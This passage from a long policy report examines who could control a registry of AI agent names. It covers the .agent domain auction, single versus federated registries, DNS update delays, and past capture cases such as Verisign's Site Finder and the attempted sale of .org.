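The highest price was $135 million, for .web in 2016. A losing applicant claimed that the winner had concealed who was behind its bid, and the legal disputes lasted for years. The .web domain still wasn't in operation when the Agent Community guide appeared this year. A similar dispute over .agent could keep it out of use while developers settle on other names.

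It is unclear how much money the domain would make. CircleID's *The TLD Fight Is On* points to weak renewal rates among newer domains, which suggests many buyers try one and let it lapse. An AI company might still pay more for .agent than it could earn from registrations, because owning the word would help promote its other products.

### What the winner would control

Nemethi exaggerated considerably in telling Dyson that an auction winner would probably "control the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". A company can already put an agent at payments.example.com, and the operator of .agent can't affect that name. Agents in Microsoft's Entra don't need a domain. ICANN may also approve close substitutes in the same round, such as .agentic. The thirteen applicants are competing for a memorable label that people may come to recognise.

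The operator of .agent would have a registry's usual powers over price, admission and removal. It could also remove an agent more precisely than the operator of .com can, because many companies would probably register a separate .agent name for a single agent. Suspending that name would leave the company's website and email working, which makes suspension less damaging and therefore easier to justify. A company that disliked the decision couldn't move its .agent name to another registry.

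If the operator sells names to anyone who pays, customers will learn no more from .agent than from .org, which Dyson says signifies nothing even though many people associate it with non-profits. Some customers would probably trust .agent anyway, and swindlers could exploit that. Strict rules would make the label more meaningful, but it wouldn't protect many people until payment companies and AI assistants started treating .agent names differently.

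OpenAI, Google and Meta are in a special position because they also make popular AI assistants. If one of them ran .agent, it could program its assistant to prefer agents with .agent names. That power would come mostly from the assistant, and the company would have it even without the domain. But a company that controlled both could make other businesses feel they had to buy a .agent name.

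## Should there be one registry, several linked ones or none?

Companies will keep registering agents elsewhere no matter who wins .agent, and two registries may give the same name to different agents. A single worldwide registry would prevent this, but its operator would have power over everyone who needed a name. One alternative is a federation, in which separately run registries recognise each other's entries under shared rules. Another is to have no registries and let agents identify themselves by their cryptographic keys.

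### The argument for one root

The best-known case for a single root is the *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (RFC 2826, 2000), from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers attached to the IETF. It argues mainly that people pass names to one another, so a name has to mean the same thing to everybody. With two public roots, customers of different internet providers could click on the same link and arrive at different websites. Similarly, an agent booking travel could pay one payments.example.com after its user's bank had checked the record of a different site with that name.

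A DNS client accepts the first answer it finds and cannot detect that another root would have given a different one. The board considered whether two authorities could share a domain, for example by having one assign all names with an odd number of letters and the other assign those with an even number. This would work, but only because both had accepted the same rules, which would make them two administrators of one set of names.

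It would also be very hard to make everyone stop using a root server that turned malicious. Resolvers, the programs that look up names, need to know the root servers' addresses in advance, and these addresses don't expire automatically. The board found that many sites had lists that were years out of date.

A critic on a network operators' mailing list replied, in *Statements against*, that the DNS doesn't inherently require a single root, because several roots could synchronise their records. This is a fair point about who runs the servers, but the operators would still have to agree on the records. If two roots receive rival claims to .agent, they must choose the same claimant to stay synchronised.

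The argument therefore supports a single set of public names, but it doesn't follow that one organisation must assign them all. The DNS divides that work among many registry operators. The Internet Architecture Board also accepted that private networks can have their own names, as Microsoft's customers do in Entra.

### Which jobs need a single answer

Directories and reputation services don't all need to give the same results. Two directories can rank the same payment agents differently, just as two guidebooks can rate a restaurant differently. Several certifiers can also vouch for the same agent. Competition is useful here because a company that one directory drops unfairly can still appear in another.

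These services do need a way to tell when their records refer to the same agent. Complaints about @paybot are no use to a program that can't tell whether it is dealing with that @paybot or another one. The board expected directories to develop for people who didn't know the exact name they wanted, and thought those directories should return ordinary DNS names. Shared names make it easier to switch between directories.

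Even unique identifiers don't have to come from one registry. An ERC-8004 identifier includes the blockchain and contract that issued it, so it can't clash with one issued elsewhere. Agents could also choose random 128-bit numbers as identifiers. If *n* agents do this, the chance that any two match is roughly *n*² / 2¹²⁹, which for a billion agents is less than one in a billion billion. But most people couldn't remember such a number or notice a wrong digit in it, and fraudsters rely on errors like that going unnoticed.

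### Zooko's triangle

Zooko's triangle, the rule that AGNTCY's directory supposedly escapes, comes from *Names*, a 2001 essay by the computer security specialist Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn. It holds that a naming system can be any two of decentralised, secure and readable, but not all three. According to *Revisiting Zooko's triangle* (2014), "secure" means that a lookup never returns a wrong answer, even if someone attacks the system.

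Two firms may both want the name "acme-payments". Without an authority, each can claim it, and a program that checks several sources will get conflicting answers. A central registry can settle the dispute, which is how the DNS works. A name computed from a cryptographic key needs no registry, because only the holder of the key can prove ownership, but it is a long string of random-looking characters. The .onion addresses on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, work this way.

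Finch (2012) objected that the three properties aren't independent. A central authority can cancel a name or give it to someone else, which is an attack on the link between the name and its owner. On this view, the DNS is secure only as long as its operators behave well. This matters for payment agents because an operator that reassigned a name could redirect the money.

Designers of blockchain names say their systems avoid the triangle's trade-off. A person registers a name by paying to record it on the blockchain with a key. The computers that maintain the blockchain agree on the order of the entries and accept only the first claim to each name. The name is readable, no central operator assigns it, and an attacker would have to overpower or corrupt much of the network to change it. *Conifer*, a paper on certificate systems, calls the triangle something researchers "once conjectured".

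Blockchain registries can guarantee that a name is unique only within a single blockchain. Anyone can start another and sell the same names, so programs still have to agree on which one to consult, which is the problem the Internet Architecture Board described. Even within one blockchain, a name leads to whoever registered it first, who may be a squatter with no connection to the company the name suggests. If the real owner loses the key that controls the name, or a thief copies it, there may be nobody with the power to restore the owner's control.

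Another approach is to give up on readable names that work for everyone and let users choose their own labels, as they do when they save a phone number under "Mum". An AI assistant could store an agent's key and show its user the label. This works well for agents the user already deals with, but it doesn't help them find a new one or judge a name in an advertisement.

### What became of the alternative roots

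Around 2000, several alternative roots, including ORSC and Pacific Root, ran alongside ICANN's. Karl Auerbach, one of ICANN's elected directors, reportedly used ORSC. Opponents of RFC 2826 pointed out that the internet had not collapsed. But few people used these roots, so conflicts between them and the main one did little damage.

At least one conflict did occur. When ICANN chose .biz as a new top-level domain in November 2000, a small company, Atlantic Root Network, was already selling .biz names in an alternative root. ICANN went ahead, and two people could then hold the same .biz name. Nearly everyone's software used ICANN's root, so hardly anyone could reach the names that the earlier customers had bought.

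Blockchain naming systems are the latest version of the same idea. Domain Incite, a news site about domain names, reports that Ethereum Name Service says people have registered over 1.6 million names ending in .eth. But .eth can't join the ICANN root, because ETH is the protected three-letter code for Ethiopia. According to *OCTO-34 Challenges with Alternative Name Systems* (Chew, 2022), the browsers Opera, Brave and Beacon each supported one blockchain naming system by default in 2022, but people who used Chrome, Firefox or Edge got an error unless they installed extra software.

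*Blockchain domains pose “significant risks” to internet, says ICANN* (Murphy, 2022) reports a warning from ICANN's chief technology officer that uncoordinated systems would inevitably produce clashing names. ICANN has an interest in saying so, though the .biz episode supports the warning. Some registry operators now want to offer the same name in both the DNS and another system, and ICANN has asked a study group to examine the risks. The group includes people from Ethereum Name Service and its competitor Unstoppable Domains.

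Agents could make it easier for an alternative root to spread. People had to change their browser settings to use one, and most never did. The developer of a popular AI assistant could add a new naming system for millions of users in a single update, and few would notice.

### Is the DNS too slow for agents?

Project NANDA argues against the DNS partly on the grounds that its updates are too slow. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) estimates the worst-case delay at 24 to 48 hours and calls this unworkable.

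Their source is an article by the DNS provider DNS Made Easy, which now appears on DigiCert's site as *DNS Propagation* (2024). The article is much less alarming, and attributes the delay to a small number of resolvers that ignore lifetimes shorter than 24 hours, in rare cases for as long as 48. GoDaddy's *What factors affect DNS propagation time?* also gives 48 hours as an upper limit, but gives a few hours as the usual time.

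For most resolvers, the delay is no longer than the lifetime the domain holder has set for stored copies of the record. In *From req/res to pub/sub*, Engelbart, Kosek and colleagues (2025) looked up the 10,000 most popular domains and found that these lifetimes clustered between 20 seconds and one hour, far below the 48-hour figure.

Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues (2023), in *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild*, tested how many resolvers keep answers past their set lifetime (TTL). They had a commercial network of home computers look up test names, and sent each resolver a different address so they could tell which one had supplied the answer. After the lifetime ran out, the same computers looked up the names again. Only 0.31% of resolvers consistently kept the old address too long when the lifetime was one hour, compared with 8.74% when it was one minute.

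Every resolver that overran a long lifetime also overran the shorter ones, which suggests that some operators enforce a minimum lifetime to reduce their workload. The problem varies by country, and in China 62% of the computers tested used a resolver that overran. The study didn't measure how long the delays lasted, but other evidence points to minutes more often than days. *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks* (2025) found no substituted lifetime longer than an hour. A mailing-list post, *DNS propagation inconsistencies across European resolvers*, described records with five-minute lifetimes that took 15 to 25 minutes to update at several internet providers.

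Two-day lifetimes do exist higher up the hierarchy. The records in .com that point to example.com's DNS servers have their own lifetime, which the registry operator normally sets (Brown, *Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP) Mapping for DNS Time-to-Live (TTL) Values*). In *Cache Me If You Can*, Moura, Heidemann and colleagues (2019) studied Uruguay's domain, .uy, whose server records had a lifetime of two days in the root but only five minutes on its own servers. About 90% of the answers followed the shorter lifetime. Because the rest did not, a company that moves its DNS to a new host may need to keep the old servers running for a couple of days. Changing an agent's address or key doesn't require that wait, and Brown's standard also lets registrars request shorter lifetimes for the higher records.

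The objection still partly holds. Afek and Litmanovich (2024), in *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values*, point out that a domain holder can't recall a wrong record once resolvers have stored it. In 2019, a mistaken update made several Microsoft services unreachable for hours. Short record lifetimes limit the damage from a mistake but increase the damage from an attack. When attackers overwhelmed the DNS provider Dyn in 2016, sites whose records had short lifetimes, including Twitter and Netflix, became unreachable almost at once because resolvers had already discarded their addresses.

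New agents can face a different delay. *DNS "propagation" is actually caches expiring* (2021) explains that resolvers also cache the fact that a name doesn't exist. If a program looks up a helper agent just before the agent's owner publishes the name, the program may be unable to find the agent for some time.

The DNS therefore can't reliably announce a change to everyone within a second. Engineers have designed ways for servers to push updates to resolvers, but Afek and Litmanovich object that the existing standard requires an open connection to every client. Engelbart and colleagues built a prototype to pass updates through relays, which makes the first lookup slower.

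Most agents probably don't need a new registry. A company can point payments.example.com at a fixed gateway and move the agent behind that gateway as often as it likes without changing the DNS record. Domain holders can also already set cache lifetimes as short as those that Raskar and colleagues propose for addresses in the NANDA design. *Upgrade or Switch* also treats improving the DNS as a serious option. It estimates 12 to 18 months for an upgrade and three to five years for a replacement, and expects some mixture of the two. Delays in DNS updates are a good reason to keep fast-changing information, such as whether a key is still valid, outside the DNS, but not much of a reason to replace its names.

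### The Legal Entity Identifier

Competing issuers can share a single set of identifiers, as they do with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who had dealings with which of its many subsidiaries, partly because no common identifiers existed. The G20 group of large economies later backed the LEI as a global code for companies and other organisations.

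The system has three levels. Financial regulators and central banks from around the world sit on an oversight committee. Below it, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, accredits the issuers and publishes all their records in a free database. The issuers compete for customers and check each applicant against official sources such as company registers.

Each code has 20 characters, and the first four show which issuer created it, so two issuers can't produce the same code by accident. Issuers also check whether the applicant already has a code. A company can move to a different issuer and keep its code, so an issuer that raises its prices too much will lose business.

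Regulators helped this federation by making the code compulsory for many financial dealings, and agent registries have no such help. Since 2018, for example, EU rules have barred investment firms from trading on behalf of companies that have no LEI. Many holders let their registrations lapse once they no longer need them, which suggests that far fewer would have joined by choice. Agents are also harder to register than companies because there may be billions of them and some will exist for only minutes. The LEI model therefore suits the organisations behind agents better than it suits each agent.

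### How browser makers police certificate authorities

Certificate authorities also compete, but no central foundation oversees them. Instead, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which authorities their own software accepts. This supervision matters because any accepted authority can issue a certificate for almost any domain, so one careless authority puts everybody at risk.

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. In 2024, Google was gentler with Entrust, which had repeatedly broken industry rules. Chrome rejected certificates Entrust issued after a cut-off date but kept accepting older ones until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers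 time to find another supplier. Since 2018, Chrome has also required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, where outsiders can spot mistakes.

Browser makers can also change the rules against the authorities' wishes. In 2019, certificate authorities in their industry forum voted down a proposal to shorten the maximum life of a certificate. The following year, Apple announced that its software would enforce a shorter limit anyway. The authorities had to comply, because few businesses would buy a certificate that iPhones rejected. The shorter limit probably improved security, but website owners had no vote on it. Google also supervises certificate authorities while running one of its own.

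For agents, the makers of AI assistants and the payment networks could play the same part by refusing to accept records from a badly run registry, without waiting for a treaty or a new institution. The main danger is that they might favour their own registries. A federation could also avoid the web's biggest weakness by letting each registry vouch only for names it had assigned itself. An attacker who broke into one registry could not then impersonate agents from all the others.

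### National registries and the ITU

Governments don't always want to leave these decisions to American companies. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Russia set up its own certificate authority in 2022, after sanctions made it hard for Russian websites to renew foreign certificates. The main international browsers don't accept it, so Russians who want to visit some local sites without warnings have to use a domestic browser or change their settings.

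*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, by researchers at CNNIC (which runs China's .cn domain), Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposes an "Agent Root" that would keep a list of approved registries and warn resolvers if any of them became compromised or malicious. It would hold no records of individual agents.

Each approved registry would add its own domain name to the agent's existing identifier. In the researchers' example, an agent from abc.com that registers under atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The DNS keeps these names unique. But the company at abc.com would depend on .cn as well as .com, and CNNIC could disable every agent name under atiagent.cn by suspending that domain.

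Capacity is unlikely to limit the design. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, enough to register a billion agents in about 15 hours. The harder problem is political, because the researchers don't specify who would run the Agent Root, and other countries may not accept a China-controlled list of approved registries.

Several countries have also made proposals to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. In June, Williams surveyed 18 ITU documents on agent identity and found that none of the draft standards was based on the DNS. Five contributions from a Ukrainian company combined certificates with other digital credentials. India's telecommunications department proposed registries that record where agents come from. One of two Korean drafts would put identifiers on a distributed ledger, and under the other, global uniqueness "is not strictly required".

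These are early drafts, and ITU standards are voluntary unless governments write them into law. A design can also avoid the DNS without being an attempt to build a national system, as Cisco's AGNTCY does. Williams, who co-wrote a DNS-based proposal, also used the survey to ask the ITU to take up that kind of work.

Governments could gain more direct control if agents found one another through telephone networks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law heard at a meeting of 25 industry and government leaders this year that such schemes often concentrate control in network operators, some of them under state influence. The center wants countries and companies to own their agents' names and set their own rules for discovery, while using open standards that work across borders.

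National registries can avoid giving different agents the same name, particularly if they all build on domain names. A more likely problem is that they will refuse to recognise one another. If resolvers in India listed only registries that India had approved, a traveller's program in Delhi might never find a hotel's booking agent in Shanghai, even though the agent had a valid name.

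## How could a registry be captured, and what prevents it?

A registry is captured when a party controls its rules and uses them for its own benefit, against the interests of those the registry should serve. Companies can do this as easily as governments can. It can happen even when the registry's technology works perfectly.

The simplest way to capture a registry is to buy it or win the contract to run it. A company could also fund so much of the registry's budget that its managers avoid upsetting the company, or fill the committee that writes the technical standard with its own employees. An operator that sets its own prices could wait until customers depend on their names and then charge more. Without controlling the registry itself, a company could control the directory that people search by default, or the badge they take as proof that an agent is safe.

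### Site Finder

Until September 2003, a program that looked up an unregistered .com name got an error. On 15 September Verisign, which ran the .com and .net registries, began to answer with the address of its own website, Site Finder. The site suggested other names and showed a search engine and advertisements. Verisign didn't have to persuade anyone to visit, because a mistyped .com or .net address usually led there. Tech Monitor reported that the site could have earned Verisign more than $20 million a year.

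The service made some sense for people using web browsers, but a lot of other software relied on the error it replaced. ICANN's *Advisory Concerning Demand to Remove VeriSign's Wildcard* (2003) describes the damage. Some spam filters stopped working because they had used the error to spot forged senders. Email to a mistyped domain went to a Verisign server. People who used to see an error message in their own language got a search page in English.

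ICANN asked Verisign on 19 September to suspend the service, and Verisign refused two days later. In *Letter from Russell Lewis to Paul Twomey*, Lewis (2003) replied for the company that several other registries already did the same, that Verisign had tested the change for months, and that users liked it. On 3 October ICANN gave Verisign until 6 p.m. the next day to comply, and threatened to enforce its contract. *VeriSign Shuts Down Site Finder* (Olavsrud, 2003) reports that Verisign agreed that day.

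ICANN used the contract to end Site Finder after less than three weeks. Internet providers and software makers had already started working around it, but ICANN's security committee thought their different fixes were making the DNS less stable.

If a travel program requested a payment agent that no longer existed, an agent registry could return a similar one whose owner had paid for the referral. A person might notice the substitution, but a badly written program might send money to the substitute.

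### The .com contract

Verisign sued ICANN in February 2004 for shutting down Site Finder and delaying Verisign's other new services. They settled by agreeing to a new .com contract, which turned out to be worth far more to Verisign than Site Finder would have been.

The old contract had capped the wholesale price, which registrars pay, at $6 a year. Accounts differ on how easily ICANN could have replaced Verisign when that contract expired. Tech Monitor reported that Verisign already had a presumptive right to renew it. In *Coalition for ICANN Transparency, Inc. v. VeriSign, Inc.* (Schroeder, 2010), a federal appeals court said that ICANN could have put the contract out to bid.

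The new contract would renew automatically unless a court or arbitrator found Verisign in breach and Verisign still failed to fix the problem. Verisign could also raise the price by 7 percent in four of the next six years without showing that its costs had risen. ICANN (2006) listed a limit on how often the price could rise among the changes Verisign had accepted after public feedback on an earlier draft.

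*ICANN Board Approves VeriSign Deal* (Carlson, 2006) reports that ICANN's board approved its deal with Verisign by nine votes to five on 28 February 2006. Eight of the largest registrars opposed it, as did ICANN's own committee for ordinary internet users. A coalition of registrars and domain holders sued Verisign under antitrust law, alleging that it had used lawsuits and financial pressure to get the contract and that competitors would have run .com for $3 a name or less. Schroeder held that these claims could go ahead, but didn't decide whether they were true.

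There is some evidence that competition would have lowered the price. When ICANN took bids for .net in 2005, Verisign won with a price cap of $4.25, compared with the $6 it was charging for .com. The comparison isn't perfect, because the .net cap expired at the end of 2006 and Verisign may have accepted a low price briefly to win.

The price of a .com name stayed at $7.85 from 2012 to early 2020, according to Kastrenakes in *.com prices could rise for the first time in eight years*. By then the US Commerce Department had agreed to let it rise again, under the same formula of 7 percent in four years out of six. It reached $10.26 in September 2024 and $10.97 on 1 November 2026. According to Domain Name Wire's *Verisign raising wholesale .com prices* (2026), it could reach $13.42 by the time the current contract ends in November 2030.

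The latest increase is only 71 cents a name, but it would bring in about $110 million a year if .com still has about as many names as in 2024, when it had 156.7 million. Verisign's operating margin was 68 percent in 2025, so if .com is typical of its business, each $10.26 name cost about $3.30 to provide. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, puts a fair price between $0.87 and $4.37 in *NTIA Commits to Nothing But Continued Coziness with Domain Name Monopolist*.

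Neither of the bodies that could have pressed for a lower .com price in 2024 got one. NTIA, a US government agency, wrote in *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) that a lower price would be best for the public, but that it had no authority to set one and Verisign hadn't agreed to a change. It also couldn't usefully threaten to end its agreement with Verisign, because prices could have gone higher without it. ICANN's *Renewal of .COM Registry Agreement 2024* (2024) states that ICANN is "not a competition authority or price regulator" and that its price clause follows the Commerce Department's rules.

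ICANN also had a financial reason to avoid a fight with Verisign. Fees from .com were about $38 million in ICANN's 2024 financial year, or 44 percent of its income from registries. ICANN gets 25 cents per name per year whatever Verisign charges, so it doesn't profit directly from a price rise, but it would be in trouble if Verisign, its largest payer, stopped cooperating.

ICANN defends automatic renewal on the grounds that it encourages operators to invest for the long term. Verisign has kept .com's lookup service, which many businesses depend on, available without interruption for more than 27 years. That is a good reason not to replace a competent operator lightly, but a weaker reason for never asking what other operators would charge.

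### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society won ICANN's 2002 competition for .org and created a non-profit, Public Interest Registry, to run the domain. By 2019 .org had more than 10.5 million names, and the registry was giving the Internet Society around $48 million a year.

On 30 June 2019, ICANN signed a new contract with the .org registry that no longer limited price rises to 10 percent a year. ICANN had received more than 3,200 public comments, and opponents argued that charities and other long-standing users couldn't easily change their domain names. In November, the Internet Society announced the sale of the registry to Ethos Capital, a recently formed private equity firm. The Register's *Internet world despairs as non-profit .org sold for $$$$ to private equity* (2019) drew attention to the timing.

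Domain Name Wire (2019) reported a sale price of $1.135 billion for the .org registry and argued that the deal made financial sense for the Internet Society, which could expect more than $50 million a year from investing the money and would no longer depend on domain sales. The buyers had an incentive to raise the wholesale price of a .org name, which was $9.93, because each extra dollar would have brought in roughly $10 million a year.

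ICANN at first said it did "not have the authority" to act on the sale of the .org registry to a private equity group, according to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But its contract with the registry required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could refuse on reasonable grounds. The sale would have turned the registry into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt.

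To reassure people, Ethos offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and proposed a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and personal data. In ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the board objected that the registry's directors would have to approve the council's members, so the new owners could control the council meant to restrain them.

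California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit, wrote on 15 April 2020 urging it to reject the sale of .ORG. ICANN rejected it on 30 April. Its board said that the letter was only one factor and that it had no general objection to private equity firms or for-profit registries. According to CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020), the head of the Internet Society complained that ICANN had gone beyond its role. The parties then ended the deal, and the Internet Society announced that the registry was not for sale.

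Nobody can know what Ethos would have done with .org, but .info is a useful comparison because ICANN removed the price caps from both domains on the same day in 2019. According to *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026), the non-profit that runs .org hasn't raised its price since then, while the price of .info has risen from $10.84 to $19 under the for-profit company Identity Digital. This comparison of two domains suggests, but doesn't prove, that who owns a registry matters more when nothing limits its prices.

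The sale failed because ICANN had a contractual right to refuse it and a state official pressed ICANN to use that right. Many agent registries will have neither protection. The Linux Foundation houses ANS in its own legal entity, so GoDaddy can't sell the project. But GoDaddy could presumably sell the ANS registry it is developing, and customers who relied on that registry would then depend on the buyer.

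### How the same routes apply to agents

No agent registry is important enough yet for anyone to capture it as Verisign captured the profits of .com. But several companies have already taken positions that would help them if one became important.

| Route | What has happened | What is only possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the registry | OpenAI, Google and Meta have applied for .agent | The winner makes rivals pay for names, or gives its own agents the best ones |
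| Paying for it | Companies that sell domains and certificates sponsor ANS | Sponsors threaten to leave if the project adopts rules that would cost them sales |
| Staffing its committee | Authors from sponsoring companies wrote the April draft of ANS | Their employers block a cheaper design that needs fewer domains or certificates |
| Setting its prices | No agent registry has enough users to charge monopoly prices | An operator raises renewal fees once thousands of programs use its names |
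| Controlling the default directory or badge | Microsoft exempts its own platforms from a limit on agent identities | An AI assistant ranks its owner's agents first, or calls rivals' agents unverified |

Domain sellers have been open about what they want from agents. In *ANS*, Bladel (2026) presented GoDaddy's case at a meeting of companies that have contracts with ICANN. He compared the expected number of agents with the number of domain names, and urged the companies to build ANS into their services and promote it at ICANN and the IETF. His sample agent was called payments.example.agent, although ANS works with any domain.

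A company can sponsor a standard that helps its business without capturing it. Engineers have to work for somebody, and companies that run domain registries know a lot about naming. Sponsorship would become capture if sponsors used their influence against the people who need agent names, for example by rejecting free identifiers that work just as well.

Bladel replies that ANS is open and subject to existing governance by ICANN, the IETF and the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets rules for website certificates. Agent Name Service makes a similar point about its public specifications, code and decisions, which its steering committee oversees. Bladel thinks the greater danger is "closed gardens", in which two or three platforms use proprietary standards, charge fees like those of app stores and make their rules in secret.

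He is right that an open specification limits a sponsor's power. If GoDaddy pushed through a bad rule, another company could use the published design to run its own registry. The argument about existing governance is weaker. ICANN regulates the domains underneath ANS but doesn't control what an ANS registry charges or whom it lists. The IETF's new working group leaves identity to others, and the CA/Browser Forum doesn't supervise the private authorities that issue ANS identity certificates.

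AI developers could gain influence through generic domains. OpenAI and Google have applied for .mcp, the name of a protocol from their competitor Anthropic. Even if the winner had to sell names to everyone, a competitor that built its products around .mcp names would have to pay OpenAI or Google to renew them.

A platform might not need a registry to control agents' names. Agent Community's *Why agents need names* warns that a platform that controlled agents' identities could decide who gets a name, which agents people can find and which count as verified. Agent Community calls this "not hypothetical", but its examples are app stores, social networks and cloud services, not agent directories. It is also an interested party. If it wins .agent, it will hold some of the same powers, though it says that holders of other domains could pass its verification too.

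Favouritism in a directory would also be much harder for outsiders to detect than Site Finder, which anyone could see by typing a nonsense .com address.

### Which safeguards work

**Separating registry from registrar.** ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) bars Verisign from acting as a registrar for .com or owning more than 15 percent of one, and requires it to give all registrars equal access. An operator without a retail business can't favour its own. This prevents one abuse of ownership but doesn't affect the wholesale price. NTIA notes that the ban on acting as a registrar isn't standard for other domains. The equivalent for agents would be to bar a registry's operator from also running a popular assistant or directory. ICANN accepted applications for .agent from OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it has no such rule for that domain.

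**Price limits** restrict what an operator can charge, but a generous limit can become the normal price. Murphy (2026) notes in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* that Verisign has always used its right to raise prices, except during a freeze in the first year of the pandemic. Nearly all other ICANN contracts have no price limit, so the operator of .agent could probably charge what it liked.

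The uncapped contracts for .org and .info include weaker protections. BTW Media explains that the operator must give six months' notice before raising most renewal prices, and customers can renew for up to ten years at the old price before the increase. The operator must generally charge everyone the same to renew. The equal-pricing rule may be the most useful of the three for agents, because it stops an operator from waiting to see which payment agents succeed and then raising the price only for those.

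**Data escrow.** Verisign must send an independent company a full copy of its registration data every week and updates on the other days, and it can't claim to own the data. If Verisign went bankrupt or lost its contract, another operator could take over. This deals with a problem from the 1990s, when Network Solutions used the customer database as leverage over ICANN. But the copy only helps if somebody has the right to replace the operator, and the .com contract makes replacing Verisign extremely difficult.

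If an agent registry also issues certificates, it would need to plan for more than handing over its data, because programs will reject its successor's certificates until they have installed the successor's root certificate. Developers could prepare by setting their programs to accept a second certificate authority.

**Portable names.** A company that can take its name elsewhere is much less vulnerable to high prices or unfair removal. Legal Entity Identifiers offer this protection in full, while domain names offer only part of it because holders can switch registrars but not registries. Agent names built on domains have the same limit. A company that left its ANS registry would still have to pay whatever Verisign charged for example.com.

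A transparency log makes it hard for an operator to give a name to a friend, or remove a competitor, and then deny it. It can't stop an operator from acting unfairly in public. ICANN published the .com contract and invited comments on it, and Site Finder was visible to everyone. A log of registrations also wouldn't show how a directory ranks its results, unless the directory recorded its rankings too and let outsiders examine them.

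**Independent review.** Namecheap, a large registrar, sought an independent review after ICANN dropped the price caps on .org and .info. In December 2022 the panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws, because its staff had made a policy decision that belonged to the board and hadn't been open about the reasons. But the panel said it couldn't rewrite the contracts, and a new cap would normally also have needed the registry operators' consent.

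ICANN's board reconsidered price caps in November 2024 and decided against them. Murphy (2025) reported in *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps* that a California court refused to order ICANN into talks with the operators. Namecheap abandoned a second case that November. After six years, it had proved its point about procedure but had not brought back the caps. Review still makes it harder for a captured board or committee to act in secret. For review to do more, an agent registry's contracts would have to let a review panel suspend a new rule while it hears the case.

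Users can in principle escape any kind of capture if they can copy the registry's software and data and start again under new management. The MCP Registry's licence lets users copy its software. A credible threat to leave might also be enough to make an operator behave.

A rival could copy .com quite quickly, since Verisign already has to give outsiders bulk access to the file that lists active .com names and their servers. But like the alternative roots, the copy would have almost no users, because computers everywhere would keep querying Verisign's servers and no network would want to switch first.

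A single company has a similar problem when it wants to leave a registry and take a new name. BTW Media lists places where a domain name becomes embedded, including email accounts, certificates, software settings and other sites' links. An agent's name might also be in customers' settings and on approved lists that the agent's owner has never seen. The owner can't update these itself, and it may lose any customer who doesn't update them.

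The cost of changing an agent's name gives the operator room to raise the price. Suppose a change would cost the agent's owner $50,000 in lost business and staff time, and the owner can borrow at 5 percent a year. The owner would then save money by staying as long as the price increase was less than $2,500 a year, even if it lasted indefinitely. A new company with no customers would refuse to pay anything close to that much extra, so the operator has a strong incentive to keep prices low while people are still choosing their names.

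Agent registries have an advantage over .com here because few programs depend on any of them yet. If enough developers accepted records from more than one registry, a company could list its agent in several and leave any one of them without asking all its customers to change their settings.

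## Who has the right to an agent's name?

A company that wants to list its agent under one name in several registries needs that name to be free in all of them, and another company may have an equally good claim to it. Trademark law often lets two companies use the same word, but a registry that issues unique names has to choose between them.

A trademark is a word or sign that customers use to identify who is behind a product. Its owner can stop other people from using it in ways likely to confuse those customers, which usually means on similar products in the same country. Delta Air Lines, Delta Faucet and Delta Dental can share a name in the United States because customers are unlikely to confuse an airline with a tap maker or a dental insurer. But only one of them can have delta.com, and it belongs to the airline. The other two use deltafaucet.com and deltadental.com.

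Some AI products already share a name with another business. Gemini is the name of both Google's AI assistant and a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange owns gemini.com. Agents could make such overlaps more common. A single agent may book flights, order taps and pay the dentist, so it's harder to distinguish two companies by their trades.

### Cybersquatting and the US statute of 1999

In the 1990s Network Solutions sold .com names to whoever asked first, and speculators noticed that big companies were slow to register theirs. Dennis Toeppen registered more than a hundred names, including panavision.com, where he posted photographs of Pana, Illinois. He offered to sell the name to Panavision, which makes film cameras, for $13,000. People called this cybersquatting, which means registering a name to profit from someone else's trademark.

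Panavision won its lawsuit in 1998, but under a law that protected only famous trademarks. In November 1999 Congress passed a broader one, the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act. It covers anyone who, with a bad-faith intent to profit from a distinctive trademark, registers, sells or uses a domain name confusingly similar to it. Courts can award between $1,000 and $100,000 per name. A trademark owner who can't find the name's holder can sue the domain name itself where the registry operator is based. Verisign, which operates the .com registry, is in Virginia, so a court there can take a .com name from someone abroad.

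### How the UDRP works

Most of these disputes aren't worth a lawsuit. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (UDRP, 1999) is a cheaper alternative that everyone who registers a .com name accepts in their contract with the registrar.

The World Intellectual Property Organization, or WIPO, designed the procedure and hears most of the cases. WIPO's guide explains that a complainant must prove three things:

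1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The first condition is easy to meet. CircleID's *Confusing Similarity of Domain Names is Only a 'Standing Requirement'* (2017) explains that meeting it only entitles the complainant to bring the case. The trademark doesn't have to be registered. CircleID's *Can an Open-Source Project Have Unregistered Trademark Rights?* describes a WIPO decision that the open-source project LIBBITCOIN had acquired rights because its community recognised the name. This could help the small projects that build many agents and never apply for a trademark.

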